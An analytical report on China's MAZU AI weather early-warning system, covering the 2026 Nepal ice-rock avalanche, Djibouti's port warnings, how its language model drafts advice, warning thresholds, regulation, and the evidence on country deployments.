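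A warning system therefore needs to monitor the lakes themselves. Satellite radar can map their area through cloud, and satellite altimeters can measure their water level. Instruments at the lake are better for detecting a sudden change because a satellite may not pass over in time. In Nepal, only a few of the most closely watched lakes have them.

Lists of dangerous lakes can also miss the source of a flood. In July 2025, a lake on top of a glacier drained into the river that crosses from China into Nepal's Rasuwa district, killing at least 11 people. Rain did not cause the flood, according to the Stimson Center's *Investigating an Emerging Climate Hazard* (2025). *The Langtang Collapse* (Rauniyar, 2026) notes that the lake was not on a 2020 list of 47 potentially dangerous ones.

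### The ice-rock avalanche of August 2026

The disaster that hit the same valley on 26 August 2026 began with a collapse of rock and glacier ice, not with a lake. The rock and ice broke off at about 5,150 m and fell 1,400 m to the valley floor. By mid-September, Nepal had confirmed more than 1,300 deaths and over 5,000 people were missing, according to World Weather Attribution's *Rapid Warming in the Himalaya Exacerbates Geohazard Cascades Beyond Adaptation Limits*.

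Friction turned some of the ice into water. The largest share of the falling mass that the fall itself could melt is

*gH* / *L* = 9.8 × 1,400 / 334,000 ≈ 4 per cent,

where *H* is the height of the fall and *L* is the energy needed to melt a kilogram of ice already at 0°C. That is a lot of water from a large avalanche, but probably not enough to explain the flood. World Weather Attribution lists other likely sources, including water under the glacier, buried ice and the river. The debris also appears to have blocked the river briefly, and the flood grew when this natural dam broke.

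The flow reached the border, 22 km away, in seven minutes, at an average of 188 km/h. It took almost seven hours to travel about 200 km downstream, so a forecast of its arrival could have been useful there. This requires a model of the flow. One common type gives the steady speed as

*v* = √[*ξh*(sin *θ* − *μ* cos *θ*)],

where *h* is the depth of the flow, *θ* is the angle of the slope, and *μ* and *ξ* describe friction. Doubling the depth increases the speed by 41 per cent, so the model needs a good estimate of the volume. Even afterwards, this was uncertain. World Weather Attribution puts the area that collapsed at about 2 square kilometres and Rauniyar at 0.2. If the slab was 30 m thick, its volume was either 60 million or 6 million cubic metres.

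It is also unclear how much warning there was on the mountain. Liu, Khatri and colleagues (2026), in *RHA Report No. NP3*, report that, in hindsight, the ice had sped up and the meltwater had turned brown. Rauniyar reports no substantial movement of the slope in the available satellite record. Both could be true, since ice can move faster while the rock beneath it stays still.

Bernard Rizk's explainer for the University of Ottawa, *Blue-Sky flood in Nepal*, quotes the engineer Hossein Bonakdari on what to monitor. Satellite radar and ground sensors can detect some slopes moving before they fail, and seismometers can detect the collapse. Seismometers recorded the collapse in Nepal, but scientists first took it for an earthquake. Software would have to distinguish a collapse from an earthquake within minutes.

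Close monitoring worked at Blatten in Switzerland in 2025, where around 300 people left before an avalanche of ice and rock buried much of the village. Such monitoring is less feasible across the Hindu Kush Himalaya, which has more than 63,700 glaciers, according to the German broadcaster DW. Monitoring only the most dangerous slopes above towns is more realistic, though these might not have included the site of the 2026 collapse.

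MAZU's weather satellites are poorly suited to this work. At Fengyun-4C's finest resolution of 0.25 km, a slab of 0.2 square kilometres would fill about three pixels, and the images would not show a slope creeping by centimetres. After the disaster, China used separate high-resolution satellites to examine the avalanche area, while MAZU supplied Nepal with Fengyun data on rain and storms, according to The Express Tribune's *China steps up satellite-based meteorological support for Nepal* (2026).

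Rain forecasts were still useful because the debris had left a new lake. Xinhua's *Ice-rock avalanche in Nepal triggers deadly mudslide in China's Xizang* (2026) puts the lake's capacity at about 2.2 million cubic metres. If 100 square kilometres of land drained into such a lake, 22 mm of runoff would fill it.

Sixth Tone links Pakistan's glacial lake warnings to local radar and satellite data, which could show heavy rain over a lake and perhaps changes in its size. To predict when a flood will reach a particular village, Pakistan's version would need water-level gauges, slope sensors or a model of the flow, but neither Sixth Tone nor Geo News reports that it uses any of these.

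## From a forecast to a public warning

The most detailed public account of how MAZU data is turned into a warning that reaches dockworkers is about Djibouti's Doraleh Multi-Purpose Port. Gales, extreme heat and short bursts of heavy rain have shut down work there, damaged equipment and caused heatstroke, according to Xinhua Silk Road's *MAZU in the Red Sea* (2026). The CMA donated version 1.0 of Djibouti's system in July 2025, and the country's National Meteorological Agency formally took it over on 18 December.

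### A warning for the port

Version 1.0 is an adaptation of MAZU-Urban, the AI agent for city hazards. A warning passes through four stages:

1. **Data.** Fengyun satellites, weather observations exchanged between countries, and the Fengqing model supply the inputs.
2. **Calculation.** The software compares the forecast with local thresholds for high heat and strong wind.
3. **Warning.** If the forecast passes a threshold, port managers and crews get a graded warning by text message and on a dashboard, up to 24 hours ahead.
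4. **Response.** Managers can move work to safer hours. The system has separate forecasts for the anchorages, main shipping channels and crane areas, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai-developed weather early-warning system expands overseas application* (2026), so they could stop the cranes while ships keep moving.

The engineers started from China's grading standards for city hazards but had to adapt them. For example, China's highest heat warning begins at 40°C, which is a normal summer afternoon temperature in Djibouti. Neither account includes the new thresholds or the share of warnings that were correct.

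It is also unclear how much of this is in daily use. The Shanghai Municipal Government reported in August 2026 that the port agent was already serving Doraleh. Nine days earlier, Xinhua Silk Road had reported that a special alert dashboard was still in development and that putting the port service into operation was a short-term goal.

### What version 2.0 adds

Version 1.0 relies on distant satellites and global data, so it can easily miss a squall that forms near the harbour. Version 2.0, which is due to enter service by the end of 2026, adds a phased-array radar that works with the terminal's built-in storm models. This type of radar steers its beam electronically instead of turning a dish, so it can scan a storm more often.

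The three-day forecast uses a finer grid, with nine cells for each old one, but it updates every six hours, which is too slow for squalls. A line of gusts 30 km away moving at 60 km/h would arrive in half an hour, and only the radar could track it.

Meteorological Technology International reports that MAZU-Urban includes a numerical model for Africa developed in Shanghai, which is another possible source of the three-day forecasts. 刘 and 陈 also report that version 2.0 will run risk models on board satellites and send targeted warnings straight to the ground. They don't name the satellites or explain how this will work, so it is hard to know how much the change will add.

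### How MAZU-Urban drafts advice

A forecast of 20 m/s gusts does not tell a crane supervisor what to do. MAZU-Urban uses a language model to turn it into advice. Slides from the China Meteorological Administration (2025) describe a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters that runs on local equipment. For a request from the port, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The user's role and the hazard determine the prompt, a set of written instructions for the language model. The 2025 version had prompts for two roles and four hazards.
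2. The language model requests the data it needs in a fixed format, such as the place, the variable and the hours. Ordinary software looks up the numbers and returns them. This is called function calling, and it means that the language model does not have to produce the weather forecast itself.
3. The model also gets relevant guidance from a knowledge base of 8,500 entries. They come from international standards, 11 Chinese cities, and the weather services of Mongolia and Macao.
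4. It combines these into a draft, for example: "Gusts of 20 m/s expected at the cranes from 3 p.m. Stop lifting by 2.30 and secure the cranes."

In *China's AI weather agent being deployed globally* (Wang Xin, 2026), Xu Chen of the Shanghai Meteorological Service says the local setup also lets users upload and analyse their own data without the developers seeing it.

There are several ways for the draft to go wrong. The model may copy a number incorrectly, confuse metres per second with kilometres per hour, or leave out a district. Small error rates add up. If a bulletin contains ten facts and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is

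1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6 per cent.

If a data request fails, the model may fill the gap with a plausible number. The software should therefore block any draft whose figures don't match the forecast database.

Unsuitable advice is harder to catch automatically. Most of the local experience in the knowledge base comes from China, and telling people to go to an air-conditioned shelter is useless where there isn't one. The language model can also write a clear, confident summary of an inaccurate forecast.

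The CMA slides report that 35 WMO members tested and evaluated MAZU-Urban, but give no error rate or other score. The members' participation shows interest in the system but doesn't show that its advice is accurate.

### Fenghe and its published test

Fenghe is the CMA's own language model for weather services. It was trained to write briefings, explain warnings and call up weather data. *AI-powered Meteorological Service System 'Fenghe'* (Li, 2025) describes it as part of a wider system with five modules, including a knowledge centre, a workshop for building agents and an evaluation lab. The accounts of MAZU-Urban name DeepSeek as its language model, so Fenghe probably doesn't draft Djibouti's warnings.

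The CMA began releasing Fenghe as open source in July 2026. According to its model card, Hugging Face's *PMSCCMA/FengHe*, it is a version of GLM-4.5-Air, a general language model, further trained on over 50 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of weather-service text and 490,000 example instructions. The released model is probably a different version from the one in Wang Muhua (2025), *Building and Implementing a New LLM-Powered Paradigm for Meteorological Disaster Warning Dissemination*, which gives 55 billion tokens and 16,000 instructions for a model about twice the size.

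The developers gave Fenghe 1,076 questions to test how well it understands requests, writes, reasons and uses tools. They report that it scored higher overall than mainstream general-purpose models. This is some evidence that the extra training helped, but the developers ran the test themselves. An overall score can also hide a dangerous weakness, because a model could gain points for clear writing while sometimes naming the wrong district.

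The number of questions also limits the precision of the scores. If a model answers 80 per cent correctly, the margin of error is about 2.4 percentage points overall, and nearly 5 points for each of the four skills if the questions are split equally among them. The test does not measure whether people make better decisions with Fenghe's text than with a forecaster's.

Fenghe is free, but running it takes a lot of memory. It has 106 billion parameters, which take up about 212 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the model card's example spreads them over eight GPUs. A small weather service would probably have to use it through someone else's servers.

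### Impact-based forecasts

The same weather can be harmless in one part of a port and dangerous in another. An impact-based forecast therefore combines the hazard with information about who or what is exposed and how easily it is harmed. In its simplest form, the expected damage is

expected damage = Σ *p*(*h*) × *D*(*h*),

where *p*(*h*) is the probability of each possible strength *h* of the hazard, and *D*(*h*) is the damage it would do.

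Damage often rises faster than the hazard. The force of wind on a crane grows with the square of the wind speed, so going from 15 to 20 m/s increases it by 78 per cent. If there is a 90 per cent chance of a 15 m/s wind, which does no damage, and a 10 per cent chance of a 25 m/s wind, which does $1 million of damage, the expected damage is $100,000. The average wind speed is 16 m/s, and someone given only that average would expect almost no damage.

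*D*(*h*) is the difficult part because it requires records of past damage. Djibouti's partners in Shanghai are helping it compile datasets, but Xinhua Silk Road does not mention damage records.

Shanghai Meteorological Service's *Preliminary Construction of Multi-Hazard Early Warning Agent for Typhoon (MAZU-TC)* (2025) describes a plan for typhoon forecasts that change as a storm approaches. Early on, forecasters monitor tropical disturbances and look up similar past storms. Later they add forecasts of the probability of landfall, then of wind, rain and storm surge, and finally of the probabilities of different levels of disaster risk. The plan also includes risk assessments for individual streets.

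A separate Shanghai prototype attempts this at neighbourhood level. *A geoAI-driven and decision-oriented methodology for multi-hazard early warning system development* describes a test in the Caoyang Xincun subdistrict with data from two typhoons in 2024. The prototype links a language model to a knowledge graph (a database of places and the connections between them) so that users can trace advice back to its source data. A test on two typhoons can show that the software runs, but not that its warnings reduce damage.

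### When to warn

Even a good impact forecast leaves the port with a choice. Let *p* be the probability of dangerous wind, *C* the cost of protecting the port, and *L* the loss that protection would avoid. Doing nothing costs *pL* on average, and protecting costs *C* whether or not the wind comes. Protection is therefore worthwhile when *pL* > *C*, or

*p* > *C* / *L*.

If protection costs 1 and the avoidable loss is 10, the port should act whenever the probability is above 10 per cent. At 15 per cent, 85 out of 100 warnings will be false alarms, but acting is still right because protecting 100 times costs 100, while doing nothing costs 150 on average.

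The table applies this to 270 days with reliable forecasts. The probability of dangerous wind is 5 per cent on 200 days, 20 per cent on 50 days and 60 per cent on 20 days.

| Policy | Warnings | False alarms | Dangerous days missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never warn | 0 | 0 | 32 | 320 |
| Warn above 50% | 20 | 8 | 20 | 220 |
| Warn above 10% | 70 | 48 | 10 | 170 |
| Warn every day | 270 | 238 | 0 | 270 |

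If crews obey every warning, the 10 per cent rule costs least, even though more than two-thirds of its warnings are false alarms. If they obey only a random share *r* of the warnings, the total cost becomes 320 − 150*r*. Once crews ignore more than a third of them, warning only above 50 per cent would cost less, provided that crews obeyed all of those warnings.

False alarms can be expensive for ports. In November 2025, the Mediterranean Shipping Company told several ships to skip the Chinese port of Ningbo because European forecasts showed severe offshore winds. Port officials said islands sheltered the harbour and winds inside were milder (Zhao, 2026, *Chinese solution provides 'early warnings for all'*). Chartering a ship can cost $100,000 a day. At that price, losing a day to avoid $2 million of damage makes sense only if the chance of that damage is above 5 per cent. A forecast for the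 open sea may greatly overstate the chance of damage inside the harbour.

The rule also depends on how much of the loss is avoidable. *Closing Africa's Early Warning Gap* (Ndlovu, 2026) cites a World Bank estimate that 24 hours' notice can cut damage by 30 per cent. If a storm would do damage of 10, the avoidable loss is only 3, and the threshold rises from 10 to 33 per cent. With ten minutes' notice, the threshold may be higher still, because crews can do less.

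No single threshold suits everyone. Pausing one crane for an hour disrupts little work, so its operator should act on a small risk, while closing the whole port requires a much larger risk. A system that sends probabilities lets each user decide when to act, but the published accounts of Djibouti's system mention only graded warnings. Choosing a threshold is also harder when people could die, since a port may reasonably accept many more false alarms to prevent one death.

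### The forecaster's judgement

Niu Zeyi told Sixth Tone that forecasters must still weigh observations and AI predictions, and use their own judgement, before authorities issue a warning. One reason is that forecasters may know about things the model doesn't account for, such as a faulty wind gauge or a festival that will fill the waterfront.

An AI weather model also produces a prediction without an explanation. With a physics-based model, a forecaster can often trace strong winds to a particular front and check whether that front exists. Researchers can change an AI model's input and see how the forecast responds, as Sun and colleagues did with FuXi Weather, so Eco-Business' *The part Chinese AI could play in predicting extreme weather* goes a little too far in describing AI forecasting errors as impossible to track and explain. But few forecasters have time for such experiments as a storm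 approaches.

MAZU-Urban's language model receives Fengqing's output but not the calculations behind it. If it writes that winds will rise because a low-pressure system is approaching, the explanation may be good meteorology, but it does not show how Fengqing arrived at the forecast.

Forecasters can use a prediction without an explanation if they know the model's record. Suppose a model has predicted gales at the port 50 times and they came 15 times. The next time it predicts one, the chance of a gale is about 30 per cent, well above the 10 per cent threshold. An explanation would be most useful for rare events, because the record is too short to give a reliable estimate. If the model has predicted an extreme gale three times and was right once, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 1 to 91 per cent.

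Human review also requires enough staff, because a tired forecaster who approves every draft delays the warning and adds little judgement. In the CMA's survey of WMO members, 72 per cent mentioned technical gaps such as staff shortages, weak monitoring and forecasting, or lack of training. The services that would benefit most from automatic drafts may therefore be the least able to check them.

Version 2.0 in Djibouti makes the problem more pressing because Xinhua describes it as adding "hands" for autonomous warning, which seems to conflict with Niu's position. A person has plenty of time to check a heat warning 24 hours ahead, but a ten-minute review would use up most of the time before a squall 15 minutes away. A sensible compromise would be to let the terminal alert trained crane crews automatically at agreed wind speeds, while a forecaster approves warnings to the public. Xinhua does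 not report whether Djibouti plans to divide the work this way.

### Who may issue a warning

Article 22 of China's Meteorological Law allows only weather stations under the official meteorological authorities to issue public forecasts and severe weather warnings. Media must use the local station's latest forecast, name the station and the time of issue, and leave the content unchanged, according to the city of Xinyang's notes on its public weather service standard (2025).

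China added rules for AI weather services in 2025. The CMA and the Cyberspace Administration of China issued them on 23 April, and they took effect on 1 June. They were the first such rules from any WMO member, according to the China Meteorological Administration's *Measures for AI Meteorological Application Services of China promulgated* (2025). Pan (2025), in *AI + Meteorology*, lists the main duties of providers:

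- register their service with the provincial meteorological authority
- obtain weather data legally, with labels showing the source and limits on use
- register their algorithms and carry out security assessments, as national rules require
- label AI-generated weather products
- pass on official warnings instead of issuing their own.

According to Akin's *China's Measures for Artificial Intelligence Meteorological Application Services* (2025), the rules also cover reviewing information before it goes out and handling complaints. Oversight depends on risk, so disaster forecasting faces stricter requirements than a weather app for tourists.

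Pan defends what he calls the "single-voice principle". He argues that as AI forecasts become easy to produce, conflicting or exaggerated warnings could confuse people, and nobody might be accountable for them. This concern is reasonable because people who receive two different warnings may wait to see which is right. Under this principle, however, if the official service misses a storm, a company whose model predicted it cannot legally warn the public. Pan also lists responsibility for AI-driven warnings among the issues that still need clarifying.

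Fenghe has completed China's filing for generative AI, according to the China Meteorological Administration's *Fenghe goes open-source as Global Initiative kicks off* (2026), but the filing doesn't prove that the model is accurate either. Its model card prohibits fake warnings, but this is hard to enforce once anyone can download the model.

Djibouti's national weather service is responsible for warning the public there, and Chinese rules do not give the CMA that authority. Xinhua reports that UN Secretary-General Guterres has praised China's cooperation for enabling countries to issue their own warnings. In practice, the software could make it less clear who is issuing a warning. MAZU-Urban can share bulletins on social media with one click, and Wang Xin lists automated alert broadcasting among its functions. Each country therefore needs to decide who may send alerts and which ones the software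 may send automatically.

### Getting the warning to people

The most common problem in the CMA's survey was limited ways to broadcast warnings, which 81 per cent of members mentioned. To address this, MAZU-Urban has a tablet version for industries such as shipping and a phone app for the public. The app can suggest nearby shelters and emergency numbers, but people need a smartphone to use it and must install it before the storm.

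Text messages work on basic phones. Jordan's version of MAZU includes a platform for sending them in Arabic, according to China Newsweek's *“妈祖”，全球走红* (2026). A standard text message holds 160 Latin characters but only 70 Arabic ones, which leaves little room for the hazard, place, time and advice. Sending texts to many phones can also be slow. At 100 messages a second, reaching 200,000 phones takes 33 minutes. Cell broadcast avoids this delay by sending one signal to every compatible phone in range of a mast.

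Radio reaches people without phones and can keep working when the mobile network fails, but the CMA slides list only online channels for sharing MAZU-Urban's bulletins: Weibo, WeChat, Telegram, X, Instagram and YouTube. A weather service would have to arrange radio broadcasts itself.

Wang Muhua reports that China sends over 3 million warning messages to the public a year, "reaching 7 billion people". That figure is about five times China's population, so it must count the same people repeatedly. It does not measure how many people understood a warning or acted on it.

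A warning protects someone only if every step works. Suppose 90 per cent of dangerous storms are forecast, 70 per cent of people get the warning, 80 per cent of those understand it and 60 per cent of those can act in time. The share protected is

0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 ≈ 30 per cent.

Perfect forecasts would raise this to only 34 per cent, while getting the warning to 90 per cent of people would raise it to 39 per cent.

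People can die despite a correct forecast, as happened in the southern African floods of January 2026. The South African Weather Service issued a red level 10 warning, its highest. At least 37 people died in South Africa and 200 to 300 across the region, according to preliminary figures cited by Ndlovu. Evacuations in Kruger National Park began only after the flooding had started, and hundreds of guests needed emergency rescue.

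Ndlovu blames poor communication and proposes a system that sends AI forecasts through WhatsApp. But by his figures, about 28 million of 60 million South Africans use WhatsApp, so the system would miss more than half the population. Better messaging also might not have helped at Kruger, where the problem may have been that nobody ordered an evacuation in time.

The most relevant part of China's offer here may be the emergency phone-call protocol in Zeng's slides. It needs no AI, but it requires advance agreement on who will close the port or evacuate the park, and at what warning level.

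## Where MAZU is used and what results are reported

Published counts of the countries that use MAZU range from seven to 141 because they measure different things. Officials in several of these countries say the system has helped them, but their published accounts contain no forecast scores.

### What the country counts measure

- MAZU-Urban, the AI agent for city hazards, was on trial in 35 countries and regions in January 2026, according to Zhao.
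- The cloud service had users in more than 40 countries in July 2026, according to China Economic Net. Chu and Zhang (2026), in *China delivers customized version of MAZU intelligent meteorological early warning system*, give more than 50 for September. Sixth Tone cites domestic media for a figure of 58 in November.
- Seven countries had a customised version in July. Peng (2026), in *China’s AI weather warning system Mazu expanding across Global South*, lists them as Pakistan, Djibouti, Ethiopia, Jordan, Mongolia, the Solomon Islands and Sri Lanka. Global Times gives eight for October, and the eighth is probably Nepal.

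These groups overlap. Djibouti and Mongolia, for example, received MAZU-Urban in July 2025 and are also on the list of customised versions.

The figure of 141 countries probably refers to those with access to Fengyun data, not users of MAZU itself. In July, China Economic Net reported that more than 130 countries and regions used Fengyun data, about three times the number it gave for the cloud service.

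Even "deployed" is a loose term. Peng reports that the seven customised versions had become part of daily operations, and People's Daily Online's *Stories of High-Quality Development* (2026) dates Sri Lanka's first use to early 2026. But on 1 November Xinhua reported that engineers were still developing Sri Lanka's system and expected it to enter service at year-end. Both accounts could be true if Sri Lankan forecasters had an early cloud version while work on the rest continued. The cloud figures are just as vague, since the reports don't include how often anyone in those countries logs in.

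On 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping said that China would bring MAZU to 30 countries over the next five years, according to Fujian Daily's *“妈祖”跨山海 共御风和雨* (2026). It is unclear whether the 30 include the seven that already had it. The CMA would need to add fewer than five countries a year if they do, and six a year if they don't. Neither rate is faster than the first year's, so the target looks achievable, particularly if a system still in development counts.

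### How the cloud service reaches users

The cloud service opens on a world map with live Fengyun data. *At MAZU's 'birthplace'* (Lin, Yu and Chen, 2026) describes five modules: monitoring, forecasting, early warning, impact-based services and customisation.

Users get finished maps instead of raw forecasts, which are much larger. A 15-day Fengqing forecast has 60 time steps, each with 69 variables at about a million grid points. At two bytes per number, that is more than 8 gigabytes, which would take about nine hours to download at 2 megabits per second. A finished map of 200 kilobytes takes less than a second at that speed.

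The CMA's National Meteorological Information Center has permanent cloud nodes in Singapore and Cairo to improve access from abroad, according to China Economic Net. A node is a set of servers that can serve nearby users. A forecaster in Addis Ababa could get a map from Cairo, about 2,500 km away, instead of from Beijing, more than 8,000 km away. This should make the website faster and more reliable, but it can't fix a slow connection in the forecaster's own office.

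For places with poor connections, the CMA offers the portable computer it delivered to Sri Lanka. The computer can connect by cable, 5G or satellite and take in local observations, according to Global Times. CCTV's *“妈祖”为何这么“棒”* (2026) reports that MAZU can also send warnings as short satellite messages to phones or receivers in areas without network coverage.

Weather services can order additional parts from a list of more than 100 projects, including observation equipment, satellite products and AI models, according to APP's *China to extend AI-powered meteorological early warning system to 30 countries* (2026).

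### Pakistan

The strongest claims about results come from Pakistan. Furrukh Bashir, who directs research and development at the Pakistan Meteorological Department, told Lin and colleagues that forecasters already had plenty of information, but it was spread across separate workstations in different formats. MAZU brings it together on one screen. This benefit is easy to believe and doesn't depend on the accuracy of the AI models.

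Bashir also said the Pakistani version improved rainfall analysis and flash-flood risk assessments during the 2026 monsoon, and gave disaster agencies extra days to coordinate evacuations. If this is right, it is the most important result reported for MAZU. But Lin and colleagues don't name a flood or a district, or say how many people were evacuated or what the extra days are measured against.

Extra days of warning are plausible for widespread monsoon rain, which global models can often predict well ahead, but less so for a flash flood in a single valley, where a storm may form only hours before. Pakistani forecasters can also see European and American forecasts, so crediting MAZU with the extra time would require showing that those forecasts gave less notice.

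The system seems to be in use. CCTV's *中国方案“妈祖”何以赋能全球防灾减灾？* (2026) reports that it has formally joined the department's operational platform and links observation, forecasting, warnings and emergency response. But Bashir told Xinhua in July that Pakistan was still working to add local information such as data on glacial lake floods, so the tool for those floods was probably incomplete when the monsoon began.

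### Papua New Guinea and Uganda

Papua New Guinea used the cloud service, not a customised version, during Tropical Cyclone Maila in April 2026. The forecaster Ruben Wamuni praised the wind forecasts for Port Moresby and told China Economic Net that the AI model had identified the rainfall and its peak intensity. Wamuni also said the Chinese report on likely impacts had made it much easier to compile information and prepare reports.

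This account is more useful than most because it names a storm, a place and the quantities forecast. Papua New Guinea's weather service could check it by comparing the forecasts from Fengqing, CMA-GFS and ECMWF with readings from Port Moresby. Even a perfect result would cover only one city in one storm, and forecasters are more likely to remember storms that were forecast correctly.

Zhao reports that MAZU-Urban successfully forecast rain over Kampala and winds at Lake Victoria in March, apparently in 2025, before the official launch. The Ugandan weather authority sent its counterpart in Shanghai a letter of thanks, which suggests that the forecasts were welcome. Zhao doesn't give the forecast or observed values.

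### Nepal

Nepal received its customised version of MAZU on 29 August 2026, three days after the ice-rock avalanche, so the system could only support the relief work. The CMA formally delivered it on 22 September at a forum in Urumqi, according to Chu and Zhang.

In a video consultation after the disaster, Nepali experts asked for satellite products and for rainfall and other observations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese meteorological technology supports post-mudslide rescue efforts in Nepal* (2026). In response, the CMA connected Nepal's version of MAZU to Fengyun products in real time and produced daily bulletins. Rain forecasts for the next few hours and days would have helped rescuers working below unstable slopes and a newly dammed lake.

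China's National Climate Centre also supplied climate indices and 60-day forecasts, Global Times reports, but these were less relevant. One index tracks El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that develops over months, so it can help with planning for a season but not with deciding whether a helicopter can fly tomorrow.

Bikash Nepal, a senior meteorologist at the country's Department of Hydrology and Meteorology, called China's rapid response "very important and highly appreciable". An unnamed colleague, quoted in the CMA's own announcement, called the products "very useful". Neither is quoted as identifying a decision that the forecasts changed.

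It is also unclear how much of the system was specific to Nepal. Three days is enough to connect existing products and centre the maps on the country, but not to calibrate forecasts against a season of local measurements. The CMA now plans to add its satellite toolbox and local hardware, train staff, and set up data sharing and consultation with Nepal.

### Sri Lanka

Cyclone Ditwah killed more than 600 people in Sri Lanka in late November 2025. The MAZU project there began at the end of 2025 with backing from the CMA and WMO, according to Xinhua. The cloud system and the computer delivered on 1 November 2026 are meant to provide graded warnings of heavy rain, heat, strong winds and cyclones.

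Xinhua reports that the project focuses on uses such as aviation weather, and that the system will also serve shipping and agriculture. Better aviation forecasts would do little for villages at risk of landslides. Dulari Gangani Fernando Asurappulige, a trainee and senior official at the Department of Meteorology, described the platform as easy to use and hoped that better forecasts would reduce losses from landslides and floods, according to People's Daily Online, but these comments are not evidence of results.

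Because the full system isn't in service yet, Sri Lanka can still record how well its current warnings perform without it. Pakistan has mostly lost that opportunity.

### Mongolia, Ethiopia, Jordan and the Solomon Islands

CCTV reports that Mongolia's version uses Fengyun data on snow cover and sends advice in Mongolian to herders' phones before snowstorms. Forecasters also use it for sandstorms. With several hours' notice, herders may be able to move animals to shelter, so livestock losses would be a natural measure of the benefit.

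Asaminew Teshome, deputy head of Ethiopia's national weather institute, told Xinhua in August 2026 that the system was installed and that Chinese experts had trained the staff, who had begun to produce forecasts for the next few hours. Ethiopia hopes to share its experience with other African weather services.

Jordan's version lets forecasters compare several models and assess risks such as flash floods, heatwaves and dust storms. Xinhua attributes this description to Haitham Al-Rawajbeh, who represents the technology sector at the Jordan Chamber of Commerce, rather than to the weather service. For the Solomon Islands, Xinhua says only that the system covers monitoring, forecasting and warnings.

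### How strong the evidence is

The evidence that people use MAZU is much better than the evidence that it works better than what they had before.

| Claim | Best evidence from user countries | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Weather services use MAZU | First-hand accounts from Pakistan, Ethiopia, Papua New Guinea and Nepal | Good |
| It makes forecasters' work easier | Bashir on combining data, Wamuni on preparing reports | Fair |
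| It makes forecasts more accurate | Wamuni on one cyclone, with no measurements | Weak |
| It reduces deaths or damage | Bashir on evacuations, with no event or numbers | Very weak |

The accounts by Xinhua, Global Times and China Economic Net don't include a verification score, a false-alarm rate or an independent evaluation from any country that uses MAZU. Niu Zeyi told Sixth Tone that independent evaluations are part of the team's approach, so the CMA or its partners may have results they could publish.

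The testimony also comes from a favourable sample. Several of the speakers were attending the AI conference in Shanghai or a Chinese training course, and Chinese state media chose most of the quotations. The speakers may be right, but users with bad experiences are unlikely to appear. If 50 countries each had three dangerous storms in a year and MAZU made a difference in one storm out of ten, there would still be 15 success stories.

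Some Chinese figures seem closer to measures of forecast performance. Fujian Daily reports that Putian, the goddess's home city, correctly warns of 98.9 per cent of rainstorms, on average 107 minutes ahead. Cao Yuan, who heads a Shanghai centre for AI in meteorology, told Zhao that the city's AI models had raised the average lead time of severe-storm forecasts to more than four hours. Neither article gives a false-alarm rate, which matters because a city could catch every rainstorm by issuing a warning every day. Both places also have far better weather observations than most of MAZU's users.

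### What a sound evaluation would compare

The most useful test would compare a weather service's warnings with MAZU to those it would have issued without it. Throughout a rainy season, forecasters could write one forecast from their usual sources, then open MAZU and write a second. The service would store both before the weather happened. Someone independent of the service and the CMA would check both against rain gauges, using the same thresholds and counting hits, misses and false alarms.

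Using the same storms for both forecasts also means that the test needs fewer of them. If *d* is the share of storms that only one of the two forecasts catches, and *Δ* is the difference in their hit rates, the number of storms needed is roughly

*n* = [1.96√*d* + 0.84√(*d* − *Δ*²)]² / *Δ*².

This gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Suppose MAZU raises the hit rate from 60 to 75 per cent, with 20 per cent of storms caught only with it and 5 per cent only without it. Then *d* is 0.25, *Δ* is 0.15, and the test needs about 85 storms. Using MAZU for one set of storms and not for another would take about 150 storms in each set. Few countries have 85 dangerous storms in a season, so several would probably need to pool their results.

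The first forecast should include whatever the service could get free from other centres. Otherwise MAZU would get credit in the test for showing a European forecast that was already available elsewhere.

Better forecasts may not lead to better protection, so a second study should look at what people did and what they lost. A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading because Early Warnings for All is improving warnings in many countries at once. A better estimate is

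effect = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) − (*B*₁ − *B*₀),

where *A* is the result in countries that get MAZU, *B* is the result in similar countries still waiting for it, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after. Suppose the share of people who get at least six hours' notice of a flood rises from 40 to 60 per cent in the first group and from 40 to 52 per cent in the second. The estimated effect is 8 percentage points, not 20.

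The plan for 30 countries would suit this method because some will get the system years before others. But if the CMA chooses the best-prepared countries first, they might have improved faster even without it. Drawing lots to decide the order among equally prepared countries would avoid this problem.

According to statistics Zhao cites, the Chinese port of Ningbo-Zhoushan, which has its own weather platform, gained an estimated 98 working hours and 370 million yuan ($51 million) in 2024. These figures are more useful than a testimonial, but they depend on an estimate of when the port would otherwise have stopped work.

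### The case for MAZU as shared capacity

Supporters of MAZU argue that it helps countries issue their own warnings instead of waiting for foreign help. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said MAZU could become one of the most important tools for international cooperation on early warnings, according to Xinhua. Guterres praised the combination of technology transfer, joint research and local training, but his remarks are not evidence of forecast accuracy.

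Zhang Xingying, who heads the CMA's international department, similarly says in Fujian Daily that MAZU is more than exported software and that training helps countries develop their own skills. The head of Cameroon's weather service, whom Xinhua also quotes, says that many African and South Asian countries have few observations and little computing power, and that cloud access lowers the cost of getting started. The WMO supports the Sri Lankan project.

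These are good arguments. Most small weather services already depend on global forecasts from abroad, so the realistic alternative to MAZU is usually a different mix of foreign suppliers. It is harder to know whether a country could keep its warning system going if China reduced its support.

### Who holds the data, pays for upkeep and trains staff

The published accounts contain little outside criticism of MAZU's terms and do not specify some important details. The CMA controls the cloud platform and could change or withdraw a product. If a country stopped collecting European and American forecasts directly because MAZU also displays them, it would lose those forecasts along with MAZU's own products if its access failed. Keeping separate access to at least one other forecasting centre would be safer.

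Pakistan has added its own radar and satellite observations to its version of MAZU, and the CMA wants a data-sharing arrangement with Nepal. Sharing could benefit both sides because storms cross borders, and Bikash Nepal has asked China for more radar and satellite information. But detailed radar, airport or port data can be commercially or militarily sensitive, and it is unclear from the reports on Pakistan and Nepal who may store, copy or reuse the data. Local hardware helps because it can process data on site, but a contract would still need to specify which data may leave the country.

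Xinhua's explainer of August 2026 lists a lack of long-term operation and maintenance after projects are complete as a general weakness of warning systems. Donated equipment needs electricity, spare parts and software updates for years. Neither Xinhua nor Global Times reports who will pay for these in Sri Lanka after the handover. More than 50 countries are using the cloud service on a trial basis, but the reports don't mention a price or an end date.

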